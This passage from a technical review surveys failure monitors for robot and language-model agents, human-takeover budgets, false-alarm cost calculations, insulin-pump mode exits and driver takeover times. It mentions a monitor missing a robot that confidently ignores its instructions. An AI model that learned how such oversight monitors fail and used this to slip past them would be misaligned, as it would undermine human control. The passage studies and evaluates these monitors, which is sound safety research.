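The tests covered three VLAs in simulation and one on a real robot arm, with some tasks kept out of the training data. On these new tasks in simulation, the better version of *SAFE* reached an average AUC of 0.78, where AUC is again the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. The best alternative reached 0.74, and STAC reached 0.65 on the VLAs it could handle. The method adds less than a millisecond per decision, while sampling ten actions made one VLA 1.5 times slower and another 2.2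 times slower. Its main drawback is that it needs failed runs. The team collected 30 for each of 13 real tasks, which is feasible with a robot arm on a table but much harder with cars. In two published examples from the real robot, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, avoid the need for failed runs. They fit a linear formula to successful runs that estimates, from a VLA's internal features, what share of the task remains. The monitor compares this estimate, r, with the share that should remain at time t if a successful run takes μ steps on average:

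score = r − (1 − t/μ)

If successful runs average 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100. An estimate that 0.8 of the task remains gives a score of 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule. A slow robot that will eventually succeed can get the same score as one that is stuck.

In 600 simulated runs, the probe separated failed runs from successful ones about as well as *SAFE*, with an AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.93. Early warning was much weaker. The table shows the share of failures each monitor had caught at different points in the run, with thresholds that allow false alarms in 5% of successful runs:

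| Share of the run elapsed | Progress probe | *SAFE* (version with memory) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 11% |
| 50% | 19% | 37% |
| 75% | 54% | 59% |
| 100% | 64% | 72% |

Therefore, neither monitor raised an alarm in more than a quarter of the failures. On a real robot, the probe's AUC for telling failed moments from normal ones was 0.87 for stacking blocks but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, far worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the VLA's features barely change when a few beans spill, because the movements look normal and the beans take up little of the image. The probe's published average over six real tasks is 0.78, the highest of the methods compared. But its six individual scores average 0.72, below the 0.76 that the same calculation gives for FAIL-Detect, an older novelty detector.

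Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two cheap signals and raise an alarm if either is high. The first is the Mahalanobis distance between the current internal features, f, and their average in the training data, μ:

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary, separately and together. For a single feature, the formula gives the squared number of standard deviations from the average. A value 6 units from the average scores 9 if the standard deviation is 2, but 1 if the standard deviation is 6. The second signal compares successive plans, as STAC does, but uses only the one plan the robot already computes at each step. It divides the difference between plans by the robot's speed, because the same change matters more during slow, precise work. It then smooths the result so that a single change of plan doesn't cause an alarm.

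This increased the time per decision by only 1–2% for the two VLAs tested. On six real tasks, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a monitor catches failures with few false alarms and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. The tests also show that a signal's performance depends heavily on the policy, so a developer can't assume that a monitor that worked for one policy will work for the next. On one simulated benchmark, STAC averaged 1.00 for the VLA X-VLA and 0.45 for another, π0.5, while FIPER's entropy score averaged 0.82 and 0.73, respectively.

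### What is lost without explicit assumptions

None of these failure detectors has a proof like the one in the 2014 design, which links the alarm to the controller's guarantee. Developers calibrate the thresholds on successful runs, which can limit the rate of false alarms but doesn't guarantee anything about missed failures. Agia and colleagues explain that guaranteeing detection would also require data from failed runs. They also describe Sentinel as detecting failures while they happen, not predicting them. Most of the studies report the time of the alarm as a share of the run, which doesn't show how long an operator would have had before the failure.

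A policy can also fail without any sign of uncertainty. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, because the policy's features look familiar and its plans agree with one another. They advise against relying on the monitor alone for safety around people. A vision-language model might detect that the robot is doing the wrong task, but probably too late if the action is dangerous.

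*RoboMATCH* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) partly returns to explicit conditions. A general-purpose AI model controls a simulated robot directly and writes checkable conditions for each operation. For example, while the robot carries an object, the object must not move more than a set distance relative to the gripper. The model is too slow to check the conditions at every control step, so a small local program does this. The program reports a missing measurement as "unavailable" instead of treating it as normal. During long movements, a violation or a missing measurement stops the robot, and the model plans again without calling a person. During short, precise movements of up to ten steps, the robot finishes the current batch before stopping.

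Across six tasks, the average score rose from 0.338 under direct control to 0.683, although the new system also changed how the model plans and how far ahead it commits. The conditions are easy to explain to an operator, unlike the novelty and entropy scores. But nobody has proved that the task will succeed while the conditions hold. The same model chooses the actions and writes the conditions, so if it misunderstands the task, both may be wrong.

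### Calling a person within a budget

None of these detectors has been tested with a person taking over after the alarm. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reports such tests. Its robot requests help from a person, whose actions then become new training data for the policy. Two separate conditions can trigger a request.

The first is novelty. The team trains five versions of the policy on different random samples of the demonstrations and measures how much their proposed actions vary. The second is risk, the estimated chance that the robot won't finish the task. A separate network, Q, learns from recorded runs to estimate the chance that the robot will reach the goal, and risk is 1 − Q. The network's target value is 1 when the robot has reached the goal, and otherwise 0.9999 times its own estimate for the next step. Even over the longest permitted run of 175 steps,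 this factor lowers the value by less than 2%, so 1 − Q is close to the probability of failure if the network has learned well.

The novelty and risk triggers cover each other's weaknesses. Threading a ring over a cylinder is a familiar step that requires precision, so a novelty trigger alone would not detect the danger. The risk estimate is unreliable in situations unlike those in its training data, which the novelty trigger is meant to detect.

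The designer sets the thresholds by choosing a budget, which is the share of time steps at which the robot may request help. With a budget of 1%, the rules are:

| Change of control | Condition on familiarity | | Condition on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot to person | Novelty is higher than in 99% of earlier states | or | Risk is higher than in 99% of earlier states |
| Person to robot | The robot's proposed action differs from the person's by less than a typical amount | and | Risk is below the median of earlier states |

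The stricter conditions for returning control to the robot prevent another takeover request a moment later. While a person is in control, the system can also compare the robot's proposed actions with the person's, which is a more direct test than disagreement among five policies.

Each trigger has its own 1% budget, so the total can approach 2%. In one experiment, novelty caused requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. A more basic problem is that the budget depends on how much time the operator has, not on how dangerous the situation is. The team recalculates the thresholds after every training episode, so a policy that almost never fails will still trigger requests in its riskiest 1% of states, and a poor policy will trigger hardly more.

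The main test was the ring-and-cylinder task in simulation. With a person available to help after training, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts. Without the novelty trigger it succeeded in 12, and without the risk trigger in 18. With no help, the trained policy completed 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, in which a person watches constantly and decides when to step in. Some of this gain may come from extra teaching, since people supplied about 44 actions per successful training run with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger. In a block-stacking task, HG-DAgger had 56 successes and ThriftyDAgger had 52. With help available, a real surgical robot routed a cable around four pegs in all 15 attempts under either method.

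### Three robots and a memory game

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. Between requests for help, the participants played a memory card game that involved matching pairs. A chime signaled when to switch to a robot that needed help, and if several did, the robots waited in a queue. Participants using HG-DAgger did not play the card game because they had to watch all three robots. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger request help when they predict that the robot's action would differ too much from a person's. LazyDAgger also has a stricter condition for returning control to the robot.

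Each session lasted 350 time steps, with these average results:

| Method | Times a person took over | Actions by the person | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, participants completed 80% more robot tasks than with the next best method and found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. They reported more mental effort and frustration with HG-DAgger, where they had to watch three robots, and with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them often and seemingly for very similar situations. LazyDAgger was about as comfortable as ThriftyDAgger, but participants completed far fewer tasks with it. Fewer interruptions therefore seem to explain much of the comfort, while the better results probably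 also depend on when the interruptions happen.

The study can't show whether people would respond in time to an urgent request, because the simulation pauses until the person presses a key and a robot that needs help stands still. With ThriftyDAgger, each robot waited for an average of 26 of the 350 steps, with no harm to the ring or the cylinder. A car on a motorway would have to keep driving while it waited or bring itself to a stop.

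## Deciding whether an alarm justifies an intervention

A detector that separates failing runs from successful ones very well can still be a poor trigger for a takeover. Its alarm may come too late for anyone to save the run, or it may interrupt a run that would have succeeded. Whether to act on an alarm also depends on how common failures are, which responses are available and how serious each kind of mistake is.

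### When failures are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a car's trips would end in failure without help. A monitor catches 90% of these failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other trips. In 1,000 trips, 10 would fail and the monitor catches 9 of them. It also raises about 50 false alarms on the remaining 990. Only about 15% of its alarms are justified, although it classifies 95% of all trips correctly. In general:

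share of alarms that are justified = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor detects, and f is the share of successful runs with a false alarm. If only one run in 10,000 fails and d and f stay the same, fewer than one alarm in 500 is justified.

A false-alarm rate of 5% per trip is harder to achieve than it sounds. A monitor that makes ten checks a second performs 18,000 checks in a half-hour trip. If the checks were independent, meeting the 5% target would require a false-alarm rate of about three in a million per check.

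The monitor may still be useful despite these figures, depending on the harm it prevents. Fifty needless alarms may be acceptable to prevent nine crashes, but not to prevent nine short delays.

### The last moment at which a response works

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured what a robot could still have achieved at each point in a run. They used two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated manipulation tasks. The simulator saved the complete state of the robot and its policy every 8 or 10 time steps. The team then restored the saved moments and tried two responses from each, several times over, with small random disturbances to the arm's movements:

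- Continue: the policy carries on as before.
- Recover: the robot follows a fixed script before the policy resumes. It freezes, lowers and opens the gripper if the last command was to close it, and then pulls back.

Either way, the robot had to finish within the original limit of 220 steps. A moment counted as recoverable if the estimated chance of success was at least 50%. To be cautious, the estimate was the 25th percentile of a Beta(k + ½, K − k + ½) distribution, for k successes in K trials. With four trials, a moment needed at least three successes to pass. Moments near the threshold got 16 trials. The latest recoverable moment in a run is its "recoverability horizon".

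The study covered 1,562 original runs, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 restarted branches. Most of the failures came from four test conditions:

| Policy and condition | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

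At least one of the two responses could have recovered 34 of the 66 failures in the first row. For the other 32, neither response would have been likely to work, even with a perfectly timed alarm. A person might have done better, but nobody tested that. In the last two rows, the script made things worse, so the same alarm can justify one response but not another.

Continuing could recover a failed run because the random disturbances sometimes nudged the robot out of trouble. The team could replay 61 of the 66 failures exactly without disturbances, and continuing never succeeded in those replays. With the script, 31 of them still had a recoverable moment.

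The opportunity usually ended early. In the first row, the median horizon was step 44 for continuing and step 64 for the script. One simple monitor, which raises an alarm when the arm has barely moved for some time, detected failures at step 133 on average. That is later than both medians, but an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, so a fair test of a monitor's timing has to compare it with random alarms.

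### The break-even false-alarm rate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated when acting on alarms costs less than never intervening. The response they priced was stop-and-reset, in which the robot abandons the attempt and starts the task again. It was not a human takeover. One reset costs 1 unit, and time has a price at which a typical successful run costs 0.1. The highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor still pays for itself is:

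f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / [1 − c × (T_s − t_fa) + C]

- p / (1 − p) is the number of failed runs for each successful one.
- d is the share of failures that the monitor detects.
- c is the cost of one time step.
- T_f − t_d is the number of steps that an alarm saves in a failing run, which would otherwise last T_f steps but stops at t_d.
- 1 is the cost of the needless reset after a false alarm.
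- c × (T_s − t_fa) is the small saving from cutting short a successful run, which would have lasted T_s steps but stops at t_fa.
- C is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start, including any failed attempts.

An illustrative example shows how small the result can be. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 fail after 200 steps each, and the monitor catches 80 of them at step 100. Successful runs last 100 steps, false alarms come at step 50, and each step counts as 0.001 units. The monitor saves 80 × 100 × 0.001 = 8 units. C is 0.1 for the successful attempt plus (1/9) × 1.2 for failures along the way, or about 0.23. Each false alarm therefore wastes 1 − 0.05 + 0.23 = 1.18 units, so the monitor breaks even at just under seven false alarms in 900 successful runs, or about 0.75%. A false-alarm rate of 5% would waste 53 units, compared with the 8 saved.

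An early alarm saves only time, since a failed run needs a reset anyway, so the benefit is small. Even with an ideal detector, which identifies every failure at step 0, false alarms would cancel that benefit if they interrupted more than 2.78–3.32% of successful runs for OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, or 2.02–2.39% for π0.5. Each range allows for differences in when false alarms occur and how long the interrupted runs would have lasted.

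Real monitors miss some failures and detect others late, so they must raise even fewer false alarms than an ideal detector to be worth using. The team tuned the simple progress monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5%, but on new OpenVLA-OFT runs the rate was 7.25%, well above the break-even rate of 1.01%. Using the monitor added 0.08 resets per completed task. The published rates imply that about two-thirds of its alarms were correct, so a monitor can be worse than none even when most of its alarms are correct. Another monitor, which measured disagreement among π0.5's sampled actions, had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, within the acceptable range for an ideal detector. The team estimated that acting on its alarms was still slightly worse than never intervening.

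Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, results on five standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 cases, but none of the 15 combinations had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. Choosing thresholds to minimise cost instead resulted in no alarms on new runs in five of eight settings. One reason for the good detection scores is that every failure in the study was a timeout, so a score based only on run length separated failures from successes perfectly.

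The result was less negative when failures were common. With the weakened policies, a monitor modelled on *SAFE* reduced costs in three of six evaluations, with the largest reduction in a condition where 34% of runs failed. Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost over never intervening by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor became clearly worthwhile on the altered tasks. These results come from simulation, with costs that the researchers chose and no damage to the robot or its surroundings.

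### Interrupting language-model agents

Two earlier studies that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cite found similar problems with AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail, and its predictions were accurate on new tasks (AUC 0.94). When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning. On a set of research questions, undoing actions reduced one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% and left another's unchanged at 70%.

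Let r be the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues and e the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. The intervention helps on balance only if

p > e / (r + e)

Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating these numbers in a pilot of about 50 tasks. In one pilot with simulated household tasks, r was 12% and e was 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test its success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the better type of intervention.

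Better prediction would not have helped much. On the research questions, a perfect predictor that intervened only in failing runs would have raised success by 4 to 8 percentage points. One agent succeeded in 57% of runs with no intervention, 51% with interventions triggered by the trained predictor, and 49% with interventions at random steps. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to succeed. This is a problem for any design that tries to warn as early as possible.

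*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why a failure probability is not enough. Two agents may both have an 82% chance of failing, yet a more capable helper could rescue only one of them. The useful quantity is the difference between the expected results of intervening and continuing. In the paper's household tasks, when the predicted risk was above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. Calibration can't separate these cases because it changes the predicted risks without changing their order. In one test, it cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions.

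Zhang and colleagues therefore restored the same moment several times, as in *RESCUE*, and trained a controller on the results of each possible action. They then tested it on 300 new tasks, with handovers to a stronger AI model:

| Rule for handing over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| When failure is likely | 48% | 37% |
| When the expected result is better | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

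The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the available intervention was weaker. The method would also be hard to apply to driving, because nobody can replay a moment in real traffic with and without a takeover. A simulator could replay it, but would need a realistic driver.

### Pricing a human takeover

The 2–3% limit from *RESCUE* can't be applied directly to cars. In *RESCUE*, a reset takes the same effort whether the alarm was right or wrong, and a failed run only wastes time and requires another reset. In a car, a takeover uses a person's time after every alarm, may come too late, and may go wrong, but it can prevent a crash, which is far worse than a reset.

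A simple version of the calculation for takeovers needs four quantities. Let L be the cost of a failure and h the cost of one takeover, including the operator's time and the interruption. Let r now be the chance that a takeover rescues a failing run, and e the chance that it spoils a run that would have succeeded. Each detected failure then gains rL − h and each false alarm loses h + eL, so the break-even rate is:

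f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × (rL − h) / (h + eL)

Slow responses lower r, long takeovers raise h, and mistakes by the operator raise e. The table uses invented numbers, with p = 1%, d = 90% and L = 100:

| Case | r | h | e | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and careful operator | 0.7 | 1 | 0.01 | 31% |
| Operator often responds too late | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 | 8.6% |
| Each takeover costs ten times as much | 0.7 | 10 | 0.01 | 5.0% |
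| Operator often makes mistakes | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | 5.7% |

When failures are severe, many false alarms may be acceptable, but the acceptable number falls quickly if people respond late or badly. The 2014 cost function has no term for late or bad responses. The calculation also treats r as fixed, although frequent false alarms may make people slower to respond.

### False alarms and trust

Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing a critical event. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most alarms are then false, which often leads operators to trust the system less and to respond more slowly and less often. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" phenomenon.

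A driver on call depends on the monitor in two ways, which psychologists call reliance and compliance. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as the tendency to accept the lack of an alarm as a true reflection of the world. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alarm sounds. A low alarm threshold makes silence more trustworthy, but people may become less willing to comply if most alarms are false.

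Evidence from driving is mixed on whether frequent false alarms reduce compliance with warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which they did and others in which compliance stayed about the same. In one study, drivers who ignored an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard. In the paper's own experiment with false alarms, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that drivers stop responding at a fixed false-alarm rate.

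*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an automated aid may be worse than no aid if its reliability falls below about 70–75%. That figure is hard to apply to takeover requests. If reliability means the share of all judgements that are correct, the monitor in the first example is 95% reliable, even though about 85% of its alarms are false.

### The MiniMed 670G insulin pump

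Medicine has the best real-world record of people living with repeated takeover requests. The MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016, was the first commercial insulin pump to adjust its own background dose for people with type 1 diabetes. In Auto Mode, it set this dose from glucose sensor readings, while the user still entered meals. Under certain conditions, it left Auto Mode and the user had to manage the dose again.

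*Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart* lists three kinds of condition that caused exits: glucose above 300 mg/dL for an hour or above 250 for three hours; insulin delivery at its maximum for four hours, followed by an hour and a half at a "safe" rate; and insulin delivery at its minimum for two and a half hours, followed by the same period at a "safe" rate. Together, these caused 58% of the 1,194 recorded exits. Users caused another 15%, and the remaining 27% had no identified cause. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* reports an average of 5.8 exits per patient per week in a trial with children aged 7 to 13.

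Many users stopped using Auto Mode. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) followed 79 people in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*. After 12 months, 26 of them (33%) had stopped using it. The Endocrine Society (2019) reported that 16 of 83 young patients (19%) at Boston Children's Hospital stopped using the system within months.

It is less certain that the exits were the main reason. The Boston researchers named both forced exits and the number of calibrations, for which users had to prick a finger and enter the result. In Lal and colleagues' study, 16 of the 26 who stopped gave sensor problems as a reason, and exits were not listed separately. People who kept using the pump also disliked the interruptions. In *Real-world, patient-reported and clinic data from individuals with type 1 diabetes* (2021), which followed users for a year, 40% disliked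 the frequent exits and more than half reported that alarms disturbed their sleep. Together, these findings support the broader claim that the combined work of calibrating, answering alarms and resuming control drove some people away from automation that was helping them.

People also sometimes fail to respond to repeated alarms. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* describes an anonymous survey in which about 25% of parents and caregivers of children with glucose monitors admitted not responding when alarms went off repeatedly.

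Medtronic designed the 780G, the successor to its 670G, to leave automatic mode less often. The new algorithm can give correction doses every five minutes, so it handles more episodes of high glucose without the user. Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022), in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, tested it with 157 people aged 14 to 75. Participants averaged 1.2 exits a week and spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode. Exits happened most often because the user had turned the mode off, a calibration was missing or the sensor had expired.

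The drop from 5.8 exits to 1.2 is not a fair measure of the improvement, because the two trials involved different age groups. The 2022 trial also had no control group, and several of its authors worked for Medtronic. Better evidence comes from the FLAIR trial, which compared the two algorithms directly in adolescents and young adults. Carlson and colleagues report that time in the target glucose range was 67% with the new algorithm and 63% with the old one, and *New closed-loop insulin systems* adds that the new system produced fewer alerts.

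## How quickly and how well people take over

The 2014 formal model describes the operator's response with a single number, T, which sets how many steps of warning the operator gets. Li and colleagues cited reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds as a guide to choosing T. Measured takeover times vary much more widely, and a driver can respond in time but do the wrong thing.

### Touching, steering and understanding

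Studies differ on when they stop measuring takeover time. The international standard defines it as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Some studies count manual driving as starting when the driver presses a button or puts their hands on the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses the driver's first conscious input instead. Studies usually detect this as a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Drivers return their hands to the wheel after about the same time in most situations, possibly by reflex, so that time reveals little about how hard the takeover was.

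The difference matters for the 2014 design because putting hands on the wheel can be enough to transfer control. If a driver grabs the wheel after 1 second but only starts to steer after 2.7 seconds, nobody is deliberately controlling the car for 1.7 seconds. A designer could avoid this gap by making the system keep control until the driver gives a definite steering or braking input.

Understanding the situation can take much longer. Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that operators who controlled an industrial process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. In that time they made predictions and decisions about the process, which they could not simply read off the instruments. An operator who has to act quickly after automatic control must do without most of this. Even on a motorway, which is simpler than a chemical plant,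 drivers who had 7 seconds to take over had low awareness of the situation in a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues.

### The spread of takeover times

The best-known summary of takeover times is a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and others, which covers 520 cases from 129 studies. According to a review by Liang and colleagues, the mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Since these are means, some drivers must have taken longer than 19.79 seconds.

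The table converts these times into distances and values of T, assuming half-second steps. T includes one extra step because the move that triggers the alarm uses up the first one.

| Time | Where it comes from | Distance at 100 km/h | Smallest T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | Top of the range cited in 2014 | 69 m | 6 |
| 2.72 s | Average of the means | 76 m | 7 |
| 7 s | Common time budget in experiments | 194 m | 15 |
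| 19.79 s | Highest mean | 550 m | 41 |

Even these values of T cover only the time until the driver's first input, and the driver then needs more time to brake or change lanes. A larger T also requires the system to start farther from failure-prone states. In the car-following example, the starting position is one step from such a state, so T cannot exceed 1.

Takeover times are also skewed to the right, so most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. A mean can hide these slow drivers. If nine drivers out of ten took 2 seconds and the tenth took 9.2, the mean would be 2.72 seconds, but the tenth driver would miss a 7-second deadline. A designer should therefore choose T from the slow end of the distribution and decide what share of drivers can acceptably miss the deadline.

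Takeover times reported from road tests are shorter. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with mean times for each manufacturer ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. They warn that times in simulators and real cars can differ substantially, but do not explain why. The difference is probably partly because companies testing automated cars on public roads generally employed trained drivers to watch the car, whereas many simulator participants are ordinary drivers busy with something else. The reports may also have used a different end point when measuring takeover time. The shorter times are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a car owner watching a film would take over.

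### Traffic, phone calls and the signal itself

A 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, which the review summarises, separated the effects of traffic and a phone conversation. These are the mean takeover times in seconds:

| Drivers | Task | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | None | 2.58 | 3.32 | 3.52 |
| Young | Phone conversation | 2.76 | 3.70 | 3.66 |
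| Old | None | 2.41 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| Old | Phone conversation | 2.62 | 3.25 | 3.56 |

Drivers took about a second longer to take over in dense traffic than in light traffic. The phone conversation never added more than 0.4 seconds, and in one case drivers on the phone were slightly faster. Within each group, the standard deviation was between 0.9 and 1.4 seconds, so differences between people were about as large as the effect of traffic. Age made no significant difference here, but in another study, where drivers had been reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61.

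The type of signal had a smaller effect. In a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, drivers who were on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual request and 2.11 seconds when the car added a sound.

Takeover time also depends on the time budget. When Gold and colleagues gave drivers 5 seconds, they took over in 2.10 seconds on average, and with 7 seconds they took 2.89. A designer who measures response times under time pressure and then sets a generous T should expect slower responses than in the test. The longer warning still left these drivers more time after taking over, because 2 more seconds of warning slowed their responses by only 0.8 seconds.

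### When more time stops helping

A very short time budget leads to abrupt braking, hasty steering and, at worst, a crash. As the budget grows, drivers have time to look around first, and their takeovers become safer and smoother. Beyond some point, safety improves little because the driver has already done everything the extra time allows. Drivers may also see a very early request as a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows, peak and then slowly decline. They have not fitted this curve to data. The decline is mostly in comfort and efficiency, so there is less reason to avoid long budgets than short ones.

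The review divides the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver's first conscious input. Across ten studies, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But in eight of the ten, researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or an even longer one, so the 6-second average partly reflects which budgets they tested. One study that tested budgets of up to 60 seconds found 10 seconds acceptable, while in another, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

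### The 2025 experiment on adaptive budgets

If people differ this much, a car could estimate how long its driver will need and adjust the warning. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested the basis for such a system with 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the driver did a memory task, pressing a button when a blue box returned to an earlier position. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash site, it beeped three times and displayed a request to take over. The driver had to move to the left lane, pass the crash and return to the right lane.

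Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in the memory task. Nobody crashed. Denser traffic made drivers brake harder, steer more sharply, come closer to the crash site and feel less safe. A harder memory task also made them come closer and feel more at risk, but had no significant effect on braking or steering.

Outcomes were best when the buffer was 5 to 6 seconds, and Liang and colleagues conclude that longer buffers would add little. The experiment only weakly supports this. The budget was always 7 seconds, so a 6-second buffer means that the driver responded within 1 second. Quick drivers may have done well because they were more skilled or the situation was easier, and they might have done as well with less time. The experiment also couldn't test buffers longer than 7 seconds.

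Drivers generally said they wanted more than 7 seconds in total. From their answers, the team derived a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Oddly, the rule gives a driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds less total time (8.40 seconds) than a slightly faster driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds (9.35 seconds).

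The rule's mean error in matching drivers' stated preferences was 13% lower than that of a fixed 7-second budget. This is a modest gain over a budget that most drivers found too short, and a longer fixed budget might have achieved something similar. No driver has yet experienced the adaptive budgets. Liang and colleagues also exclude sudden cut-ins, where the car has to request a takeover or act immediately. Car C's move in the 2014 example is a sudden cut-in, so an adaptive budget would not help there.

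*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires and eye tracking to analyse 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, apparently from the same experiment. It compared situational awareness with spare capacity, which is the driver's ability minus the demands of the task. Drivers with greater awareness responded faster, especially in reflexive actions such as reaching for the controls. Spare capacity was more closely related to the quality of the takeover. A fast response can be a bad sign if it involves braking hard in front of other cars. The drivers rated their own awareness and capacity after each takeover, so a takeover that went well may have raised their ratings.

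### Putting the person into the model

In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) modelled the operator in more detail than the 2014 design does. Their example is a drone that photographs six points on a road network. The drone mostly flies itself, while the operator steers the camera, decides whether a picture is good enough and chooses the road at certain junctions. If a picture is bad, the drone circles and the operator tries again.

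In the model, the operator's chance of taking a good picture depends on skill, workload and fatigue. In one setting, a fresh operator succeeds with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload, and the two workload levels are equally likely. After ten tasks, the model multiplies both probabilities by 0.7 for fatigue, so the average chance falls from 85% to about 60%. The synthesis program accounts for this when it plans the route.

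The program can also plan for a particular operator. The best plan for one mission used 8 units of fuel with an operator who always avoids dangerous zones. With an operator who tends to choose a road through such a zone, the best plan used 5 units but exposed the drone to danger.

Making these plans requires knowing the probability of each choice the operator might make. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried a game in which the operator may choose any road, much as the operator in the 2014 model may do anything. In the worst case, the operator sends the drone around in circles forever. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues assumed that the operator sometimes leaves the choice to the drone. A compromise is to allow a limited range of probabilities, which researchers could narrow as they collect data on real operators.

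The study's operator data are fictional, although they follow general trends from research on human performance. The model also omits response time and loss of awareness, which Feng and colleagues leave for future work. It therefore shows how a synthesis program could plan around an imperfect person, but it can't help a designer choose T.

Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, did test real people. They were concerned that autopilots disengage when they can no longer cope, which may be the worst moment for a pilot to take over. Their alternative is to monitor the "capacity for maneuver", the share of a control surface's range that is still unused:

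c = 1 − |u| / u_max

Here u is the current control input and u_max its limit. If the limit is 3 and the autopilot is using 2.25, a quarter of the capacity remains. In their model, the pilot takes over when the remaining capacity changes in a way that would be unusual in normal flight.

Fifteen people, including one airline pilot, tried this on a laptop with a joystick. They had to keep a ball, representing the aircraft's nose, on a moving line. The autopilot did this at first, until a simulated fault made the aircraft slower to respond. A sound then told the participant to take over, at one of three times:

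| Alert | Delay after the fault | Average tracking error | Rise in error from the 10 s before the fault to the 10 s after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 s | 354 | 82 |
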